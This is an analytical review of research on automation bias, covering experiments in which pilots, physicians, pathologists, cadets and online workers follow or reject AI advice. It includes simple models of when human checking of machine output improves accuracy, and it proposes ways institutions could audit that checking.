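Some AI systems explain their answers, but Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that these explanations often fail to improve people's decisions. Technical explanations can be too demanding to assess, and even simple ones can reinforce misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Explanations also give the supervisor more to check, because they come from the same system as the answers.

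### Saving effort or trusting too much

Researchers offer two main explanations for why people don't check. One, which Mosier and Skitka put forward, is that people use the machine as a mental shortcut, because they tend to avoid effortful thinking when something easier seems good enough. The other is overtrust, which means believing the machine is more reliable than it is.

A little arithmetic shows how the two differ. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the cost of letting the error through, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

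p × d × L > c

Suppose a records office loses 20 minutes to each misfiled document, and a one-minute check catches 80 per cent of errors. If the software misfiles one document in ten, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes on average, so the clerk should do it. If the software misfiles one in a hundred, a check saves about ten seconds and isn't worth a minute. Clerks who trust the software too much may skip worthwhile checks because they underestimate its error rate. Others may have a good idea of the error rate but skip the check as a shortcut, either because they are unwilling to take the minute or because they never weigh the error rate against the time a check takes.

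The flight experiment contains evidence for both. Students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. This is hard to explain by overtrust alone. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (Skitka's discussion states the opposite, which contradicts the reported correlations.) This fits overtrust, but the students gave their estimates afterwards, so the correlations could also arise because students who checked more noticed more of the aid's mistakes and made fewer of their own.

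Skitka tested the shortcut explanation more directly by removing the effort of looking. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each of 18 versions of the story stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students decided which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

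That conclusion is too strong. Reading two percentages in a story is much easier than interpreting instruments in flight. In the prescribing experiment, almost half of the students who opened an entry that contradicted a false alarm still followed the alarm. They may have skimmed the entry, which would fit the shortcut explanation, or read it and believed the software instead.

In two more of Skitka's scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, one source recommended doing something and the other recommended carrying on as normal. Students tended to favour action. In the reactor story, they leaned towards shutting down the plant whether the computer or the gauges recommended it. The aid in the flight experiment always prompted students to act, so some of their commission errors may also reflect a preference for acting.

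An experiment could separate effort from trust by varying them independently. Researchers would tell people truthfully how often an aid fails, confirm that they believed it, and then put the evidence either one click or ten clicks away. If people with the same belief checked less when it took ten clicks, that would show that effort affects checking independently of trust. The researchers would also keep the number of clicks fixed and vary the aid's failure rate, to see how much people's beliefs about it affect their checking. The prescribing experiment came close to the first test, because some cases had eight medicines to check and others had three. Students spent a smaller share of their time in the reference when the list was longer (20 per cent compared with 34), but they opened the entry for the dangerous medicine about as often and made no more of these errors.

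### What office workers report

The main evidence on trust in everyday office work is a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 people had done with generative AI in their jobs. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether various kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

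The reasons people gave for not thinking critically match the terms in the formula quite well. Some did not realise that the output needed checking, or trusted the AI with routine tasks where little was at stake. Some were short of time or did not see checking as part of their job. Others did not know the field well enough to improve the answer by checking it.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, which can differ greatly from what they did, as with the pilots who remembered signs that had never appeared. It also can't establish that trust causes people to think less, because the effect could run the other way. Someone who seldom examines an AI system's answers will seldom find mistakes in them, and may become more confident in the system as a result. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses an answer unedited may have thought carefully before leaving it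 unchanged. The survey supports a link between trust and checking across many kinds of work, but it doesn't show how many errors people missed.

### Whether "bias" is a fair word

Calling these errors a bias suggests that something is wrong with the supervisor's thinking. One objection is that relying on a good machine is usually sensible. The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, and a doctor who looked up every medicine would have little time for patients. Every failure to check looks foolish in hindsight because the experimenter knows which of the machine's outputs are wrong. Another objection is that the word "bias" draws attention away from the system's design. It seems unfair to blame the user if a system displays a descent angle and a descent rate in almost the same way, or makes "accept" the easiest button to press.

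The best reply to the first objection is to apply the test for complacency, which compares how often people check with how often the known error rate warrants checking. The students in the flight experiment checked less often than even their own estimate of the error rate warranted. They thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong, knew the gauges were always right, and could check an instruction against a gauge or the map on the same screen. Their mistakes had no consequences outside the laboratory, which may excuse some of the shortfall, but the experimenters had asked them to be accurate.

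It is harder to judge whether the students in the prescribing experiment were complacent. For those included in the analysis, the software failed in half of the cases where it was switched on. At that rate, they should have checked far more than they did, but nobody had told them the rate, and they could reasonably have expected prescribing software to do much better. A fair standard has to use the error rate that supervisors know or could have learned, so an employer who has never measured that rate has no good basis for calling staff complacent.

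The objection about design still stands despite the comparison, because a supervisor may check too little for reasons outside her control. If the records office gives its clerk eight seconds for each document, she will check too little however careful she is, and the office should give her more time.

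## How often people follow wrong advice from AI systems

A supervisor who gives the same wrong answer as a machine might have made that mistake without its advice. To find out whether the advice misled her, researchers need to know what she would have answered alone, so the standard method is to have her answer before she sees the advice and then let her change her answer. If she changes a right answer to match wrong advice, she has made a commission error.

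Suppose the records-office clerk classifies 100 documents before seeing the software's proposals, all of which are wrong. She gets 70 right and, on the other 30, happens to pick the same wrong category as the software. After seeing the proposals, she switches ten of her right answers to the software's wrong ones. She now agrees with the software on 40 documents, but only ten of those errors came from following its advice.

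Some studies count any agreement with an AI's wrong advice as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation with doctors training as radiologists, classed a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This measure also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

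The same count of changed answers can give different rates, depending on which documents are included in the total. The clerk changed ten correct answers to wrong ones. That is 14 per cent of the 70 documents she had first classified correctly, and 10 per cent of the 100 for which the software proposed a wrong category. If the software also proposed the right category for another 100 documents, it is 5 per cent of all the documents she saw. Published studies differ in which of these rates they report.

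Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice also reveals the opposite error, in which someone keeps a wrong answer after seeing the right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. A clerk who rejected every proposal would catch every error, but her review would be useless because she would also reject every correct proposal.

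Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice changes the task. They have to think about the case at least once, and they may then want to defend their answer. Many real decision aids show their suggestion straight away, so these experiments may find fewer commission errors than happen at work.

### Pathologists and cadets

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

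In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the experts changed their answer to agree with the system. They went from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 errors are about 7 per cent of all 560 assessments, within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher in cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

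Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who wrote 27 per cent the first time could easily write 23 per cent two weeks later. Every participant had the AI in the second round, so there is no way to tell how many answers would have crossed the threshold without it.

The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points when they used AI. An aid can make most estimates more accurate and still move some across a threshold that affects treatment.

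Rosbach and colleagues also measured *anchoring*, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight a person gives the advice is

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1, the experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. This is more than the 0.3 or so that people typically give to advice, but it isn't an error in itself, because averaging your own estimate with an independent one of similar quality is usually a good idea. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less far.

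Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a simpler task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and gave a final answer. Chance determined whether the recommendation was right.

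In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

The public had less reason than the cadets to trust their own answers. In the practice rounds they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. But that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because it remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

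Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but accept that they cannot prove it. Their model offers little support for the role of AI training, since people with more AI knowledge and experience were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The model also left out other differences between the groups. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets earned a small course credit for taking part.

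Both the cadets and the public changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so some of what researchers call automation bias in such experiments may be a general readiness to take advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still being tested. The description made no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a tested adviser would be sensible in a real command post, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

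### When the advice comes first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. They assessed the scans both with and without AI, a comparison the mammography experiment lacked. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

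| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | Same scans rated clear with AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The drops in the mammography columns are larger than the harm from wrong advice, because they also include the benefit of right advice. For example, if the least experienced radiologists would have rated half of the scans correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points and right ones raised it by 30. The brain-scan columns show only the harm, because they compare readings of the same scans with and without the false alarm. But each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the finding that the most experienced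 readers were unaffected is tentative.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, examined whether training in AI protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

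Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's first choice was right in about 62 per cent of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who got the flawed cases right may never have seen the bad advice.

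The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't make physicians immune. It cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it, or whether the physicians would have done better with no AI at all. Nor did they record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so nobody can count how many right answers they abandoned. (The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* went on to test a remedy with 72 physicians.)

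### What raises or lowers the rate

Experience helped in all three studies that used images. In the pathology experiment, the weight given to the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the most experienced group gave it about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent as readily as novices when other tasks compete for their attention, but a radiologist reading a single scan can use what she knows.

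The pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their answers with the AI relied on it more. The second result could mean that confidence leads people to rely on the system, or that people feel more confident after agreeing with it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the effort of correcting an AI system's errors. The 2,784 participants were recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

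As the researchers had predicted, people who had to do this extra work made fewer corrections and let more errors through, which fits the idea that people avoid effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because some of them looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who only had to click, and there was no difference after statistical adjustment. The results therefore don't clearly support advising employers to make corrections as easy as possible.

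Attitude to AI was a better predictor of performance. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence.

The advantage of scepticism depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored people on seven figures, four of which were wrong. A hypothetical sceptic catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 30 per cent of correct figures, while a hypothetical enthusiast catches 55 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct figures. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 70 per cent of the time and the enthusiast about 66 per cent. When one figure in 20 is wrong,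 the sceptic is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the enthusiast is right 79 per cent. An employer who picked sceptics to supervise a fairly accurate system could therefore get worse results.

In the aircraft experiment, trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues asked about attitudes after the task, which could have changed people's opinions, while Beck and colleagues asked a week before it. Kahn's participants had also seen each aircraft for ten seconds at most, while Beck's could study each table for as long as they liked. A general distrust of AI may matter more when people have time to check the advice.

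The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathology experts had a ten-second countdown in half of their assessments. They changed a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. However, these wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, 0.54 compared with 0.48. Counting only the answers that crossed the 25 per cent line would have missed these differences. With so few errors, the difference in their size could be chance, but the shift in weight is firmer evidence because it covers all the assessments.

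Rosbach and colleagues cite some experiments in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced reliance. One reason for the difference may be that advice also takes time to read. The tumour estimate was a single number an expert could read at a glance. If the advice were a page of reasoning, a hurried person might skip it and go with their first impression. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a long queue of cases rather than a clock on the screen.

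### Rejecting right advice

Counting cases of algorithm aversion takes as much care as counting cases of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1 per cent of trials with the public and 44.4 per cent of trials with cadets, far above both groups' rates of automation bias. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The published counts don't support that conclusion. They imply that a trial counted as aversion whenever the AI was right and the person kept their first answer. The AI was right in about half of the trials, and 45 per cent of all trials counted as aversion, so people kept their answer about nine times in ten when the advice was right. Many of them must already have had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's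 first answer. A proper rate of aversion would include only people who were wrong at first and were then shown the right answer.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing those of AI systems. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. Teams abandoned a right answer much less often, although the rate rose above 10 per cent when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong one. It would be misleading to call the teams' rejection of correct advice aversion to algorithms, because they were also following the AI that confirmed their mistake.

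Teams that were good at the questions were not necessarily good at using AI. One strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much, while teams in the middle came closest to relying on it the right amount. The experience that helps people reject wrong advice may also make them slower to accept correct advice. That caution would be reasonable for an expert who is usually right, but it leads to more avoidable errors as the AI becomes more accurate than she is.

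Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. The physicians may have rejected good advice, or the way they phrased their questions may have kept them from getting it.

People can also reject correct advice because they don't understand the task well enough. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21 per cent marked it as correct. Most of the others probably had no objection to algorithms and would have rejected the same figure from a colleague.

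Beck and colleagues also tested the common idea that people trust a machine less after seeing it fail. They cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed people overall. In their own experiment, the first three AI figures were either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. But participants received no feedback on their answers, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to change their opinion of the AI.

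### Planted errors and invented cases

In most of these experiments, the advice is wrong far more often than an employer would tolerate. It was wrong in half of the aircraft trials, half of the altered physicians' cases, and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Researchers use such high error rates because studying rare errors would require thousands of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography figures cannot be applied directly to practice for this reason.

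The more often a system's advice is wrong, the more wrong decisions it causes. If people follow 18 per cent of the wrong advice they receive and half of the advice is wrong, it causes wrong decisions in 9 per cent of cases. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong and people follow wrong advice at the same rate, it causes wrong decisions in fewer than four cases in 1,000.

Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review for the finding that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments that plant many errors therefore probably underestimate how often people follow a wrong recommendation at work.

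Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Beck and colleagues based theirs on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. People caught 82 per cent of wrongly copied numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Supervisors would therefore look much more reliable in an experiment that used only copying errors than in one that used only rule errors. It is also unclear how many of the missed errors people would have made without the AI, because nobody did the task without its suggestions.

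The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a working AI system and the errors it naturally made. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images but had substantial error rates on the rest, partly because they came from collections unlike the one the researchers had trained it on. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) went further by using a commercial AI system on real screening scans. But half of the scans came from women with cancer, while in ordinary screening nearly all the women are healthy. A radiologist who expects half of the scans to show cancer has good reason to take a marked spot seriously.

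Invented cases leave out much of what a professional would do about a doubtful recommendation. A physician in a clinic can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and a mistake has consequences for both physician and patient. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measuring clinicians' reliance on AI, or their performance on the AI's own task, often fails to show when the AI is useful to them. Working in a clinic could also increase errors, because physicians there face interruptions and waiting patients that are absent from a 75-minute experiment.

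Employers could get more realistic figures from their own work. Supervisors would record an answer for each of a random sample of cases before seeing the machine's, and someone else would later establish which was right. The clerk's employer could do this with a few hundred documents, but if the software were right 98 per cent of the time, 500 documents would contain only about ten errors for her to follow or reject.

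## When a human check improves the result

A supervisor who sometimes follows wrong advice may still be worth having, because she also catches errors. But she can do harm too, by changing answers that were right. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that she catches and corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that she wrongly changes. After her review, the error rate is

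e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she leaves in place and the second is the errors she adds. Her check therefore helps only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose software assigns a subject heading to each of 1,000 catalogue records and a cataloguer checks them all. She corrects half of the wrong headings (d = 50 per cent) and replaces 3 per cent of the right ones with wrong ones (f = 3 per cent). If the software gets 10 per cent wrong, she corrects 50 of the 100 wrong headings and introduces errors into 27 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 77 wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent.

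The library then buys better software, which gets only 2 per cent of records wrong. The same cataloguer, working as well as before, corrects 10 of the 20 wrong records and spoils about 29 of the 980 right ones. This leaves about 39 records wrong and raises the error rate from 2 to 3.94 per cent. Even if she caught all 20 errors, she would still introduce about 29 new ones.

With these values of d and f, her review does harm once the software's error rate drops below f/(d + f), or 5.7 per cent. For her review to help, d has to be more than nine times f when the error rate is 10 per cent, and more than 49 times f when it is 2 per cent. She can usually raise the ratio of d to f by changing only the headings she is sure are wrong, but then she catches fewer errors. To catch many errors while spoiling few right headings, she has to get better at telling right headings from wrong ones as the software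 improves.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured how well 12 people with teaching experience could tell wrong scores from correct ones when reviewing an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had planted 26 wrong scores. Judging by their ratings, the reviewers would pick out the planted error from a pair of one wrong and one correct score about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If such ratings follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, a reviewer with that ability who caught half of the errors would also reject about 15 per cent of the correct scores. That reviewer would improve the result only if the AI system was wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time.

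The formula assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the cataloguer's corrections are right. In the two library cases, d and f are also assumed to stay the same as the software improves. Wrong corrections are easy to allow for, but the other assumptions need more care. If a fifth of the cataloguer's corrections replace one wrong heading with another, d drops from 50 to 40 per cent, and her review does harm when the software's error rate is below 7 per cent, instead of 5.7.

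### Rare errors are harder to spot

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1 per cent of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

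Clinics also differ from laboratories in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment with a similar result. People missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 50 per cent of trials, 16 per cent when they appeared in 10 per cent, and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent.

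Evans and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous mark a target. The second change is partly sensible, because an ambiguous mark is probably harmless when cancer is rare. It should also reduce false alarms, which fell from 27 to 20 per cent in the mammogram study, though that difference could be chance. In the library, d and f might both fall as the software improves. If the software gets 2 per cent of headings wrong, and the cataloguer catches 40 per cent of those errors but spoils 2 per cent of the right headings, she leaves about 32 wrong records, which is fewer than 39 but more than the 20 she started with.

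*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but they fall further short of relying on it as much as they should. So as a system improves, its supervisors probably catch a smaller share of its errors and still overrule too many of its correct answers.

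A supervisor's alertness can also change from one case to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. They fixed 12 of 24 such errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the error. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single value of d can hide a lot of variation.

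### Some errors cost more than others

If M is the cost of leaving one of the machine's errors in place and S is the cost of an error the supervisor adds, the check is worthwhile when

e × d × M > (1 − e) × f × S

With the better software, the cataloguer corrects ten records and spoils 29, so her review still improves the catalogue if M is more than about three times S, as it may well be. The software's errors might be headings for the wrong subject, which keep people from finding the book, while her mistaken changes might mostly be headings that are a little too broad. Her mistakes could also be the more serious ones, and then her review would do more harm than the count of errors suggests.

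Checking also takes the worker's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft that an AI system produces. In one example, she takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an error she misses wastes 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent, of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through at a constant 0.85 per cent, because she spends less time on drafts that are less likely to be wrong. A better machine makes her faster, but her finished work gets no more accurate until the machine is good enough to leave unchecked. The model has no equivalent of f, since the worker never spoils a correct draft. Adding one would raise the error rate above which checking saves time.

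### People and machines may fail on the same cases

A cataloguer who gets 90 per cent of headings right on her own won't necessarily correct 90 per cent of the software's errors. If the software fails on obscure books, she may find those books hard as well.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias and the behaviour of AI systems. They compared the most common answer from three people recruited online with the answer of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The people's answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model's 65.3 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, the people's answer would also have been right on about 62.5 per cent of the questions the model got wrong, but it was right on only 36.7 per cent.

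People still had plenty to contribute, since they were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions. The model was right and they were wrong on 15.5 per cent. For a supervisor who always replaces the model's answer with her own, these figures are e × d and (1 − e) × f, so she would make the result 2.8 points worse. Someone who could always tell which answer to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent.

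When people saw the model's suggestions, which were three possible answers with reasons, their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions the model got right, so their overall score barely changed. The loss could matter more than the gain where some errors do more harm than others. On one set of tasks, people recognised 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans on their own but 81.2 per cent with the suggestions. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

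### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

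In one of those experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They removed a net 17 of every 27 errors the AI made, so d must have been at least 63 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

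These averages are now mainly of historical interest. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out, the experiments mostly used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants the right answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its answers. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other features of those studies may explain the difference.

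People have found it harder to improve on the results of stronger systems, as the formula predicts. In the experiment by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own, while physicians who could use it scored 76 per cent. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that a lie-detection model was 90 per cent accurate, but people who saw its predictions were 76 per cent accurate. To score 14 points below the model, they must have overturned at least 15 per cent of its correct answers.

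In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases were faster and 5.3 points more accurate with an AI assistant. That is a good reason to give reviewers the assistant, but it doesn't show that the reviewers improved on what the assistant would have done alone.

One possible remedy is to send people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI system checking facts was more accurate than a typical person overall, but less accurate when its own confidence was low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to use this pattern on a wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answered 68.9 per cent of them correctly, and people answered 49.9 per cent correctly. The best rule for choosing between their answers reached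 69.3 per cent, a gain of about four questions in 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones, and no guide at all on tests of spotting deception. Shi and colleagues also tried many such rules, which on average did slightly worse than the better of the two sources. Both teams recruited people online, and specialists might have caught more errors.

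Another remedy is to keep the human judgement independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on ten existing datasets. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and decides. In the other, the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

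The averages also show where advice goes wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI was right in about 770. People at first disagreed with about 210 of its right answers and 130 of its wrong ones. They switched to the right answers only 34 per cent of the time and rejected the wrong ones 80 per cent of the time, so they corrected about 104 errors and introduced about 139. The second person corrected and introduced about 61 each. On this rough arithmetic, the independent procedure does better than advice mainly because it introduces fewer errors, and it is about as accurate as the AI alone.

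Pooling human and AI judgements can improve accuracy when their errors differ enough. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed either kind alone. But *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any rule for combining judgements that never does worse than the group's weakest member, in any possible setting, must in effect always follow the same member. An institution therefore has to find out what kinds of errors its own staff and software make.

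### What an institution has to measure

To learn whether its check helps, the library needs to keep both the software's heading and the cataloguer's final one. It can then give the records she changed to a second expert, who judges both headings without knowing which is which. Records she left alone can't affect the comparison. With the better software, she would have changed about 39 records in 1,000, and the expert would find that she improved ten and spoiled 29. If some errors matter more than others, the library should give those errors more weight before comparing the totals.

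This inexpensive audit shows whether she does more good than harm, but not how many errors she misses. The expert must also assess a random sample of the records she left unchanged to estimate that number. Even a complete audit would give only a rough estimate of d. If she caught ten of the 20 errors in 1,000 records, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 27 and 73 per cent.

The library could get a more reliable figure by planting known errors, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends. Evans and colleagues showed that this is feasible in a busy workplace, since no radiologist reported recognising a planted scan. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones and be almost as rare. The library has to remove them before the records reach the catalogue.

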